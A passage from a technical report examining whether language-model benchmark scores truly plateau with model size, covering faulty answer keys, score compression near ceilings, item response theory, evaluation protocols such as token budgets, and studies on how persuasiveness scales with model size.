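The logit of a score q is ln(q/(1 − q)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The term φ(date) is a smooth trend over time, and "late" is 1 after a cutoff date and 0 before it. The effect of size is β in the early period and β + θ in the late one, so θ measures how the effect of size changed.

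| Benchmark | Size effect, early | Size effect, late | Best attainable score at 13 billion parameters, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 0.25 | 0.76 | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.47 | 52% |

The size effect grew on both benchmarks, so this model provides no evidence that size stopped helping. On MATH, however, larger models can add at most six points to the 94% score, while scores on MMLU-Pro can still rise much further.

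Whether scores appear to flatten also depends on which models the researchers include. Among base models, which have had no post-training, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. The best scores after post-training rose with compute much more consistently. A chart of base models from many developers could therefore appear to show a plateau even while the best score attainable after post-training is still rising.

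Adjusting for date may not separate its effect well from that of size if nearly all the large models are recent and nearly all the small ones old, because few models of different sizes then share a date. Date is also a proxy for everything that changed over time, so the regression cannot correct for differences between developers whose models came out in the same month.

### What a clean comparison holds fixed

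The safest way to test for flattening is to train a whole series of models for the comparison. Luo and colleagues gave all 117 models the same basic design and source of training text, and used fixed rules to set each model's proportions, learning rate and batch size. They tested every model on the same code, after checking that it did not overlap with the training text. A benchmark study could follow similar rules, and should also use the same post-training, questions and protocol at every size.

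The best learning rate may change with model size, so a fixed recipe should bring each model equally close to its own best performance, even if that requires different settings at each size. Nezhurina and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each training run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recommend running many trials at small sizes, where each takes little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million.

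The amount of text each model is trained on should be chosen explicitly. Luo and colleagues trained models of different sizes with the same total compute, so larger models were trained on less text. A model with 6.4 billion parameters trained on 127 billion tokens had a loss of 0.257, while one with 2.3 billion parameters trained on 341 billion tokens had a better loss of 0.254. In the 117 original runs, loss fell with model size at every fixed amount of text, but someone who saw only those two models might conclude that size had stopped helping with code. A developer who wants to know whether a larger model is worth building should give each size an amount of text that suits it, and report that amount.

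The researcher should choose model sizes that are far apart and leave the largest out of the fit. Lourie, Cho and colleagues did this when they compared the two normalization designs, fitting curves at 4 and 34 million parameters and checking them at 134 million. To test for flattening, the researcher would choose the curve and the smallest gain that matters, then predict the largest model's score with an interval before running the benchmark on it. A score below the whole interval would be evidence that the gains had shrunk faster than predicted from the smaller models.

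## Can a benchmark stop registering gains that are still happening?

Models may still be improving as fast as before even when a developer has shown that their gains in score are shrinking. The benchmark may mark correct answers to some questions as wrong, and nearly all the other questions may have become easy. Or it may have too few questions at the difficulty level the models are just learning to handle. Adding more questions of the same kind solves none of these problems, because the problems affect the expected score as well as the measured one.

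### Faulty questions and the ceiling

A faulty question may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording, or its automatic test may reject correct work. Write e for the share of faulty questions, a for a model's accuracy on the sound ones, and g for the share of faulty questions on which its answer happens to match the key. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × g

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, and a larger model is one percentage point more accurate than a smaller one on the rest. If both models match the wrong keys equally often, the measured gain is 0.95 points, so the errors hide almost none of the improvement. But a better model gives the right answer more often, so it may match wrong keys less often. If the smaller model matches 50% of the wrong keys and the larger one matches 31%, the larger model loses 0.95 points on those questions and the two models get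 the same score.

Recent audits found very different error rates in different benchmarks. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance reported on 12 models that had answered 5,406 MMLU questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the answer the models shared was right in 61 of the resolved disputes. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of all the questions, which is a minimum if nobody checked the undisputed ones. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Stanford AI Lab gives an error rate of up to 5%, or 88 questions, although 88 is closer to 7% of the 1,319 in the usual test set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, are broken.

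| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Score of a model that passes everything else |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | at least 1.2% | at most 98.8% |
| GSM8K | 5% to 6.7% | 93.3% to 95% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | about 30% | about 70% |

A model can score above the figure in the last column if some faulty tasks let wrong answers pass. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit that found incorrect code changes that SWE-bench had accepted. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because a low ceiling makes its models look better.

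Faulty questions can change which model appears better. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before researchers revised the benchmark and second from the top afterwards. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without the questions that an automatic checker had flagged. Removing questions with writing errors, such as unclear wording, moved models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing questions at random did. Removing questions that may have been in the training data, or that seemed to contain shortcuts to the answer, did not change the ranking.

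An audit can also introduce bias. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of questions about long documents, takes its corrections from questions that one system answered confidently but got no credit for. Wrong keys are common among such questions, so checking them finds errors efficiently, but it leaves the overall error rate unknown. It can also favour the system that picked the questions, because it overlooks cases where that system's mistake matched a wrong key. A developer who checked only the largest model's failures would tend to exaggerate the gain from size. A fairer audit would check every question that any of the models failed, plus a random sample of the rest.

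All three models in the invented family missed the same 50 questions. If all 50 had wrong answer keys, a perfect model could score at most 90%. If the three models had answered those questions correctly, fixing the keys would raise all their scores by ten points and leave the gains unchanged at 4.0 and 1.6 points.

### Compression near the top

Equal gains in ability also raise the score less as it nears the ceiling. Suppose the expected score follows a logistic curve in ability, so that each added unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7. The table shows equal steps in ability on a 500-question benchmark with no faulty questions and uses the unpaired standard error of the gain.

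| Ability | Expected score | Gain | Standard error of gain | Gain in standard errors | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | | | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 3.0 points | 7.7 | 70 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 110 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 230 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 570 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1,490 |

Sampling error also shrinks near the top of the scale. A gain from 95.3% to 98.2% is 2.6 standard errors, which is significant, but a gain of the same size starting from 80% would be only 1.2. However, gains shrink faster than sampling error does. Close to 100%, the gain from each equal step in ability is proportional to the share of questions the model still gets wrong, while the standard error is proportional to the square root of that share. Each further step therefore takes two to three times as many questions to detect as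 the one before.

The compression of scores near 100% also affects the choice of the smallest gain that matters. A model that scores 98.2% can gain at most 1.8 points, so with a two-point margin every comparison with a larger model would count as a plateau. But going from 98.2% to 99.3% removes more than 60% of the remaining errors, which could matter a great deal to someone who relies on the answers. Near the top, it makes more sense to define the margin as a share of the remaining errors.

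The invented family's scores are too low for compression to explain much of the slowdown. On the logistic scale, the models' abilities are 1.15, 1.39 and 1.49. If the second step had been as large as the first on that scale, the largest model would have scored 83.5%. A straight-line rise in scores would have put it at 84.0%, and it actually scored 81.6%. Compression therefore accounts for about half a point of the 2.4-point shortfall from the straight line.

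A ceiling below 100% would explain more of the slowdown in scores. With a ceiling of 82.6%, the three scores would fit two equal steps in ability exactly. But on 450 of the 500 questions, at least one model matched the answer key, so the ceiling is at least 90% unless many of those matches were luck. With a ceiling of 90%, equal steps would have taken the largest model to 83.0%, which is above its actual score. A developer with per-question results can make this check.

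### Easy and very hard questions in one benchmark

Benchmark scores can also plateau in the middle of their range. For example, 80% of a benchmark's questions might have difficulty 0 and the other 20% difficulty 10, on the same scale as ability. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

| Ability | Easy questions | Very hard questions | Overall score | Gain |
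|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.0% | 70.5% | |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.2% | 78.6% | 8.1 points |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 80.2% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 100.0% | 11.9% | 82.4% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 7.6 |
| 12 | 100.0% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 7.6 |

Ability rises by two units with each row, but the score nearly stops rising around 80% and then climbs again. Someone who tested only the first three models would see a slowdown much like the one in the invented family.

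The results for individual questions help tell the two cases apart. The models with abilities 4 and 6 would differ on only about ten questions out of 500, because nearly every question is either very easy or almost impossible for both. The medium and large models in the invented family differ on 68, so this mixture doesn't explain their scores. A benchmark with a wider spread of difficulties would have a less pronounced flat stretch and more disagreement between models.

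*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) derives flat stretches of this kind from a theory of how models learn. It assumes that a language model learns concepts from texts, and that the number it can learn is proportional to its number of parameters. Concepts give the model skills, which come in levels, and a skill at one level requires certain skills from the level below. The theory links two skills at the same level when the model has the prerequisites for both and the two skills have appeared together often enough in its training data. A model can combine any two skills connected by a chain of links.

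Their explanation for sudden improvement comes from the mathematics of random networks. If each skill at some level has c links on average, the share γ of skills in the largest connected group satisfies

γ = 1 − exp(−c × γ)

The only solution is zero when c is below 1, but the group grows quickly when c is above 1. A task that needs m skills from that level succeeds with probability at least γ^m, which makes the rise even sharper.

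| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the largest group | Success on a task that needs four skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | at least 12% |
| 2 | 80% | at least 40% |
| 3 | 94% | at least 78% |

A benchmark's score is then an average over tasks at different levels, weighted by how common each kind of task is. Nayak and Varshney give an example with 100 levels. When the tasks cluster around one level, accuracy rises once, smoothly. When 40% of them cluster around level 20, 40% around level 60 and 20% around level 95, accuracy rises three times. By their formula, the flat stretches should lie near 40% and 80% accuracy.

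Nayak and Varshney's account of plateaus is theoretical, and the evidence for it is a numerical example. They compared other parts of their framework with published training results, but they chose the three clusters themselves and did not fit them to any benchmark. The theory also leaves out training time. They suggest that a plateau means scores may rise again with further scaling. That is true if harder tasks remain and larger models can learn them, but a plateau caused by faulty questions would look the same in the overall score and would never end. A researcher would have to check whether the unsolved questions are sound to tell which it is. Even then, a developer could not use the theory to work out how much larger the next model has to be.

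### How common saturation is, and what delays it

The 60-benchmark study by Akhtar and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how often benchmarks reach this state. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score statistically alike and are also approaching its ceiling. To measure this, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by its standard error to get R, and calculate

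saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. The 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 48% of the total, have an index of at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The index covers only the first half of the definition. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would get the same index as five tied at 98%. The researchers acknowledge that it is often hard to separate saturation from stagnation, where models tie well below the ceiling. The 48% therefore includes both.

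The share also depends on how the study calculates the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 82% and the fifth 80% on 500 questions. The index is 0.97 (very high saturation) with the study's enlarged standard error, but 0.52 (moderate) with the ordinary one. When the study recalculated the index with the ordinary standard error, only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting the saturated ones.

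The researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark and looked for those that went with saturation.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Age | Saturated share of 43% for benchmarks under two years old and 55% for those over five years; not significant on its own, but among the most consistent factors in a joint analysis |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks were less saturated |
| Expert curation | Less saturation at comparable ages |
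| Private test questions | No meaningful difference |
| Open-ended answers | No meaningful difference from multiple choice and similar formats |
| Several languages | Less saturation, but these benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |
| Questions built from templates | No significant difference |

Some of these findings are weaker than they look. The index depends on the number of questions, since a larger benchmark has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap. Part of the link between size and saturation therefore comes from how the index is calculated. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that keeping a benchmark private doesn't help. The finding on expert curation is more useful for test designers, although the researchers warn that benchmark age differs between the groups and could explain part of it.

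Scores on a difficult benchmark could also approach the maximum quickly. Suppose the best score rises from 5% to 95% in a year, which is about 5.9 units on the logistic scale. If it rose at a steady pace on that scale, it would spend only about nine months between 10% and 90%. If the models changed in many ways besides size during that year, we could not tell from the rise how much size contributed.

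When one benchmark no longer separates the best models, another still may. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that the five best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other on that benchmark but spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Part of this contrast comes from selection, because picking the five highest scorers on one benchmark tends to narrow their range there more than on other benchmarks. A fair comparison would also take the top five on GPQA Diamond and measure their spread on SWE-bench Verified.

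### Item response theory

Psychologists who design tests for people have long dealt with questions that are too easy or too hard. Their standard tool, item response theory, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on one scale. A common version is

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

where k is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets k to 1 for every question. A third version adds a minimum probability for lucky guesses. A computer fits all the abilities and difficulties at once to a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

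Putting the scores on an ability scale undoes the compression but adds no information, because it stretches the sampling error along with the gain. Suppose two models with abilities 3 and 4 answer 500 questions of difficulty 0 and score 95.3% and 98.2%. On the ability scale, the gain is 1 with a standard error of 0.40, so it is 2.5 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.6 for the raw scores.

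The theory is most useful when researchers want to change a benchmark. Because questions and models share a scale, researchers can add harder questions, test some models on both the old and new ones, and compare all the models, including those that never saw the new ones. Adding 100 questions of difficulty 4 to the 500 would cut the standard error from 0.40 to 0.23, while adding 100 of difficulty 0 instead would cut it only to 0.36.

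Fitted difficulties can also help find faulty questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used an indicator based on the theory to look for them in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. Of the 200 questions the indicator ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. Of all the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The causes included mechanical labelling rules and errors copied from older datasets.

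The method has several assumptions that language models may violate:

- The simple versions assume one ability. If larger models improve at recalling facts but not at arithmetic, a single number hides the difference.
- Answers to different questions must be independent once ability and difficulty are known. Groups of questions about one passage break this rule, as they do for ordinary standard errors.
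- A question's difficulty must be the same for every model. A model that saw the question in training will find it easier than its ability would predict.
- The estimates depend on which models and questions are in the table, so they can shift when a new generation of models joins it.

The units of the ability scale are also open to dispute, because any transformation that preserves the order of the models fits the data equally well if the curve changes to match. On the logistic scale, abilities of 2, 3 and 4 show steady progress. If a researcher used the odds of a right answer instead, the same three models would be at 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6, and progress would seem to accelerate. The choice of scale can therefore change whether gains are shrinking, but not whether there is any gain at all, because two models with equal ability are equal on every such scale.

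### The evidence from General Scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to build scales that have meaningful units and do not depend on the other models in the study. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Each additional level means that one would have to gather ten times as many people to be fairly sure that at least one could answer. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average rank correlation 0.86).

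A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. To estimate it, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the model's success at each level, using only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. They had also removed the roughly 12% of original questions on which two grading models disagreed, probably including some with wrong answer keys.

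If the ceiling and compression were hiding steady progress, these scales should reveal it. But on nearly all 18 scales, the researchers found clearly smaller gains between the second-largest and the largest model in each of two families, Meta's LLaMA 3 and a set of Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model.

The study covers 15 models, but only nine belong to these two families, and the finding rests on two steps between four models. The paper shows its ability estimates only in charts, but it also gives each model's overall accuracy, so we can calculate the gain in accuracy at every step.

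| Family | Parameters | Increase in size | Gain in accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 1 to 3 billion | 3.0 times | 16.2 points | 34 points |
| | 3 to 11 billion | 3.7 | 8.5 | 15 |
| | 11 to 90 billion | 8.2 | 18.2 | 20 |
| | 90 to 405 billion | 4.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 to 7 billion | 4.7 | 20.2 | 30 |
| | 7 to 14 billion | 2.0 | 14.3 | 48 |
| | 14 to 32 billion | 2.3 | 5.0 | 14 |

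Sampling error does not explain the last step in either family. With 16,108 questions, the largest LLaMA model's 3.8-point gain is about seven unpaired standard errors above zero, so the model did improve. The result is a slowdown, not a plateau, unless a gain of about four points is too small to matter.

It is harder to say whether size caused the slowdown. The gains per tenfold increase vary from step to step, and the LLaMA family had already slowed between 3 and 11 billion parameters before speeding up again. The largest LLaMA model is from version 3.1 and the four smaller ones are from version 3.2, so the last step changes the version along with the size. The Qwen models all learned from the same teacher, and their gains may shrink as they approach its level. Each size also has only one training run.

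The scales could also understate the gains of the strongest models if those models have abilities near the top of the range. The top level groups all questions at level 5 or harder, so estimates of abilities above 5 rely on the shape of the fitted curve. The researchers also add an imaginary point at level 20, where they set the curve to zero, and give it half the total weight in the fit.

The finding is therefore modest evidence that returns to size were shrinking among models of up to 405 billion parameters, and that a benchmark ceiling does not fully explain this. The finding does not cover many later models. Epoch AI's capability index, which also uses item response theory, is a better source for those.

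## How far does a plateau depend on the way the test is run?

Even a benchmark with sound questions of the right difficulty can show a false plateau if the protocol keeps larger models from using their ability. A very generous protocol can also produce one, by letting smaller models catch up.

### How a protocol can flatten a curve

Suppose the 50 questions that every model in the invented family missed are sound but take more tokens to answer than the budget allows. With a larger budget, the small model might answer 5 of them correctly, the medium model 15 and the large model 30.

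| Model | Score with the original budget | Score with a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Medium | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Large | 81.6% | 87.6% |

The gain from medium to large would rise from 1.6 points to 4.6. It would also become significant (p = 0.01) if the large model's 30 questions included all 15 of the medium model's. Developers can check for this problem by looking at how the failed runs ended. If most of them stopped at the token limit, the limit may be holding the scores down, but if the models gave wrong answers with tokens to spare, the cause is probably something else.

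The number of attempts allowed per task can widen or close the gap between two models. The table shows the gain from a smaller to a larger model when each gets one attempt per task, and when each gets ten and needs only one to succeed.

| Chance of success per attempt, smaller and larger model | Gain with one attempt | Gain with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 8.7 points |
| 20% and 40% | 20 | 10.1 |
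| 60% and 80% | 20 | 0.0 |

Scoring a single attempt per task hides progress on tasks that both models nearly always fail, while scoring the best of ten hides progress on tasks that both can usually solve. The best-of-ten score also reflects real use only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

Missing tools can also hide a larger model's advantage. The larger model may be able to identify which calculation a problem needs when a smaller one cannot, but if neither can run code, the larger one may get the arithmetic wrong and fail the problem too.

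Pass-or-fail scoring can hide progress on long tasks, such as one with 32 consecutive steps where a run ends at the first failed step.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the task | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19.4% | 15.3 |

Between the first two rows the model gets four times as far, but its pass rate barely moves.

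A prompt may also suit one model and not another. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had chatbots try to change people's minds about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. They told some chatbots only to persuade, and others to rely on information. The table shows how much each raised the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

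| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

GPT-4.1 came second with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. Its score fell by 4.4 points, about 2.7 standard errors, while the other three models' scores changed by about one standard error or less. These models come from four developers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. But if GPT-4.1 had been the largest model in a family, a researcher who used only the information prompt could have concluded that size had stopped helping.

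### What happened when researchers raised the budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studies inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. It tests three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also includes earlier results from the UK's AI Security Institute, where most of the team work, on two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

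Each model made five runs at every task, with a token budget well above the usual one. When a run grew long, the model replaced its earlier work with a summary and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any was correct. The run ended early if the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. On the five main benchmarks, the researchers ran everything twice, and in only one of the two did they tell the model after each answer whether it was correct.

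| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 points | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | three of six |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | mostly the newer ones |
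| Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | one of six, or two when told which answers were correct |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | none |
| Capture-the-flag (hacking puzzles) | 71 | | 50 million | | all ten |
| The Last Ones (a simulated 32-step attack) | 1 | | 100 million | | three of five |

The TerminalBench gain looks small because the largest token budget was only about a third above the upper end of the usual range. At the same rate of gain, a tenfold increase in tokens would add about nine points, compared with about one point on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench.

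The last column depends on a rule of thumb. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat if it rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of the token budget, which is a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 runs in each condition, so one late success adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4. A single run can therefore decide whether a curve counts as flat. On FrontierMath, one late success in 60 runs adds 1.7 points, and the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to 1.4 of the 12 tasks. The results are much more reliable for benchmarks where every model behaved alike.

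All six models flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. Nearly every run ended because the model was repeating itself, and at most 0.5% reached the 10-million-token limit. Longer runs did not help, but allowing repeated answers raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points, with most of the gain coming within three answers. Dividing the same budget among ten separate runs, of which only one had to pass, raised the pass rate from 50% to 78%. The researchers suggest several reasons why longer runs did not help: the questions may depend on knowledge the models lack, the language model that graded the answers may not recognise further improvement, or the setup may not suit this benchmark well.

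The study shows how a fixed budget could flatten a curve over model size. Newer models solved more of the tasks, and on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the hacking puzzles they improved mostly on the harder ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones were still improving at 10 million tokens. A low budget would therefore have cut off more of the newer models' successes than the older ones'. Because the study varied budgets and model generations instead of size, it can't show whether any curve over size is flat.

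Ten separate runs, by contrast, tended to help older models more than newer ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Scoring the best of ten short runs would therefore make the generations look closer together, much as majority voting narrowed the gap between the two DeepSeek models.

Readers often cannot tell which protocol produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the five main benchmarks. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit, 47 did not state a time limit and 34 did not state the number of runs per task.

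### A ceiling on persuasion by a single message

Researchers reported strongly diminishing returns to model size in political persuasion under one protocol and later measured the returns under another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten US policy issues. Twenty-two were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same 10,000 examples so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison. The sizes of the other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are not public. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each and got similar results with larger assumed sizes.

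The experiment had 25,982 US adults. Each read one message, except the control group, who read none, and then rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A message from a model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters added 1.26 points, or 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3).

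The researchers described this as sharply diminishing returns and suggested that persuasiveness may soon reach an effective ceiling. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), they called the same line a log scaling law. Both descriptions fit, because if every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points, each extra billion adds less than the one before. A steady gain of 2.9 points per tenfold increase is a plateau only if gains of that size are too small to matter.

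A ceiling also requires the gain from each tenfold increase in model size to shrink, and the evidence for that is weaker. The two largest models were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. But the rules for assigning participants gave Qwen1.5-7B only about 350 readers, compared with about 2,400 for each of the largest models. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the smallest reliably detectable gap would be about four points, and the fitted line predicts a gap of 4.7.

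The researchers also tested for a bend by adding the square and cube of log size to the regression, and neither term was significant. In an exploratory analysis, they then compared several other curves by leaving out each model in turn and predicting it from the rest. A log-logistic curve, which levels off, had an average error of 1.40, slightly better than 1.47 for the straight line and 1.51 for a power law. The log-logistic curve predicts that a model with 30,000 billion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the power law predicts a difference of perhaps five points.

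The best argument for a ceiling is that larger models may be more persuasive only because they complete the task better. The researchers scored each message for task completion, giving one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. They estimated that models averaging two points or fewer did not persuade people at all, and that persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After they adjusted for this score, the link between size and persuasiveness was no longer significant. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the full three points, so if task completion explains why larger models are more persuasive, still larger ones have little left to gain from it.

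Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this analysis cannot establish the cause, because task completion may be correlated with another ability they did not measure. They add that larger models may have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text does not bring out.

### The same question in conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a later study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested models in conversation. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants read a single message instead. GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with a single message and 9.0 in conversation, and GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9 and 10.5.

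The researchers measured size by the compute used in pretraining, across models that spanned more than four orders of magnitude.

| Protocol and models | Size measure | Gain per tenfold increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, all models | parameters | 2.90 points | 1.50 to 4.31 |
| Conversation, all models | training compute | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Conversation, models with identical post-training | training compute | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
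| Conversation, models with their developers' own post-training | training compute | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The two studies agree that persuasiveness rises with size, and their intervals overlap. One measures size in parameters and the other in compute, but the difference matters little here. In the Qwen1.5 series, for example, parameters increased 144-fold from the smallest model to the 72-billion-parameter model, and compute increased 180-fold. If training text instead grew in proportion to parameters, a tenfold increase in parameters would mean a hundredfold increase in compute, and the conversation slope would be about 3.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

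For a model ten times the size of the largest ones, the log-logistic curve predicts less than one extra point from a single message, while the straight line fitted to the conversations predicts 1.6. The researchers suggest that conversation may bring greater returns to scale than single messages. But the slopes do not establish this, since the measured slope for single messages is, if anything, steeper. A direct test would randomly assign people to a message or a conversation at every model size. The conversation study did this only for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both very large models.

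Among models with their developers' own post-training, the slope could be zero or about as steep as in the models with identical post-training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are equal in estimated scale. That difference is larger than the predicted effect of a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much compute. On a chart of their own, these models would appear to plateau, possibly because of differences in post-training. Persuasion training also raised the effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o.

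Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message, although their study was much smaller.

Other evidence suggests that persuasiveness has kept rising. In the single-message study, no model was significantly more persuasive than messages written by people. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, conversations with newer models raised support for a policy on immigrants' tuition by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in experiments that included elite debaters. Post-training and format changed along with the model in these studies, so they do not isolate the effect of size.

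### What a flat curve under one protocol supports

Hackenburg and colleagues limited their conclusion to single political messages written by models with no special training in persuasion and no information about the reader. A plateau claim needs similar limits. If the developer of the invented family collected enough data to rule out a gain of two points or more, they could justifiably claim that, between 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, the expected score on this benchmark rises by less than two points with this prompt, token budget, set of tools, number of attempts and scoring rule.

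To extend the claim beyond that protocol, the developer would have to find the same flat curve in tests that give the models a better chance to use their ability.

| Part of the protocol | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Many failed runs stop at the limit | Raise the budget until another doubling helps no size of model |
| Attempts | Models occasionally solve tasks that they usually fail | Report scores for one attempt and for several |
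| Tools | Many failures come from arithmetic or missing information | Repeat the test with code execution or search |
| Prompt | The order of the sizes changes with the wording | Tune the prompt equally hard for every size, on separate questions |
| Scoring | Most tasks score zero at every size | Give partial credit |

General AgentBench gives a small example of checking a plateau under different protocols. Its curves levelled off or fell under all three ways of prolonging the runs. Each repeated test must still rule out the smallest gain that matters, and the developer should choose the protocols in advance and correct for the number tested.

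A flat curve under one protocol doesn't by itself show why it is flat, because faulty questions, a tight budget and a real limit on what size can add may all produce the same scores. It also doesn't show how models beyond the tested sizes would score, how the tested models would do on other tasks, or whether pretraining loss has stopped falling, since the loss can keep falling while a benchmark score stays flat.

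## What do scaling laws predict about benchmark scores?

The best-known scaling laws predict pretraining loss rather than benchmark scores, and they predict that loss falls by smaller amounts as models grow. A flat benchmark score therefore doesn't by itself show that the scaling laws have broken down, though people often conclude that it does. Predicting a score also requires knowing how scores depend on loss, and researchers disagree about how well that relationship can be known.

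### The loss formula

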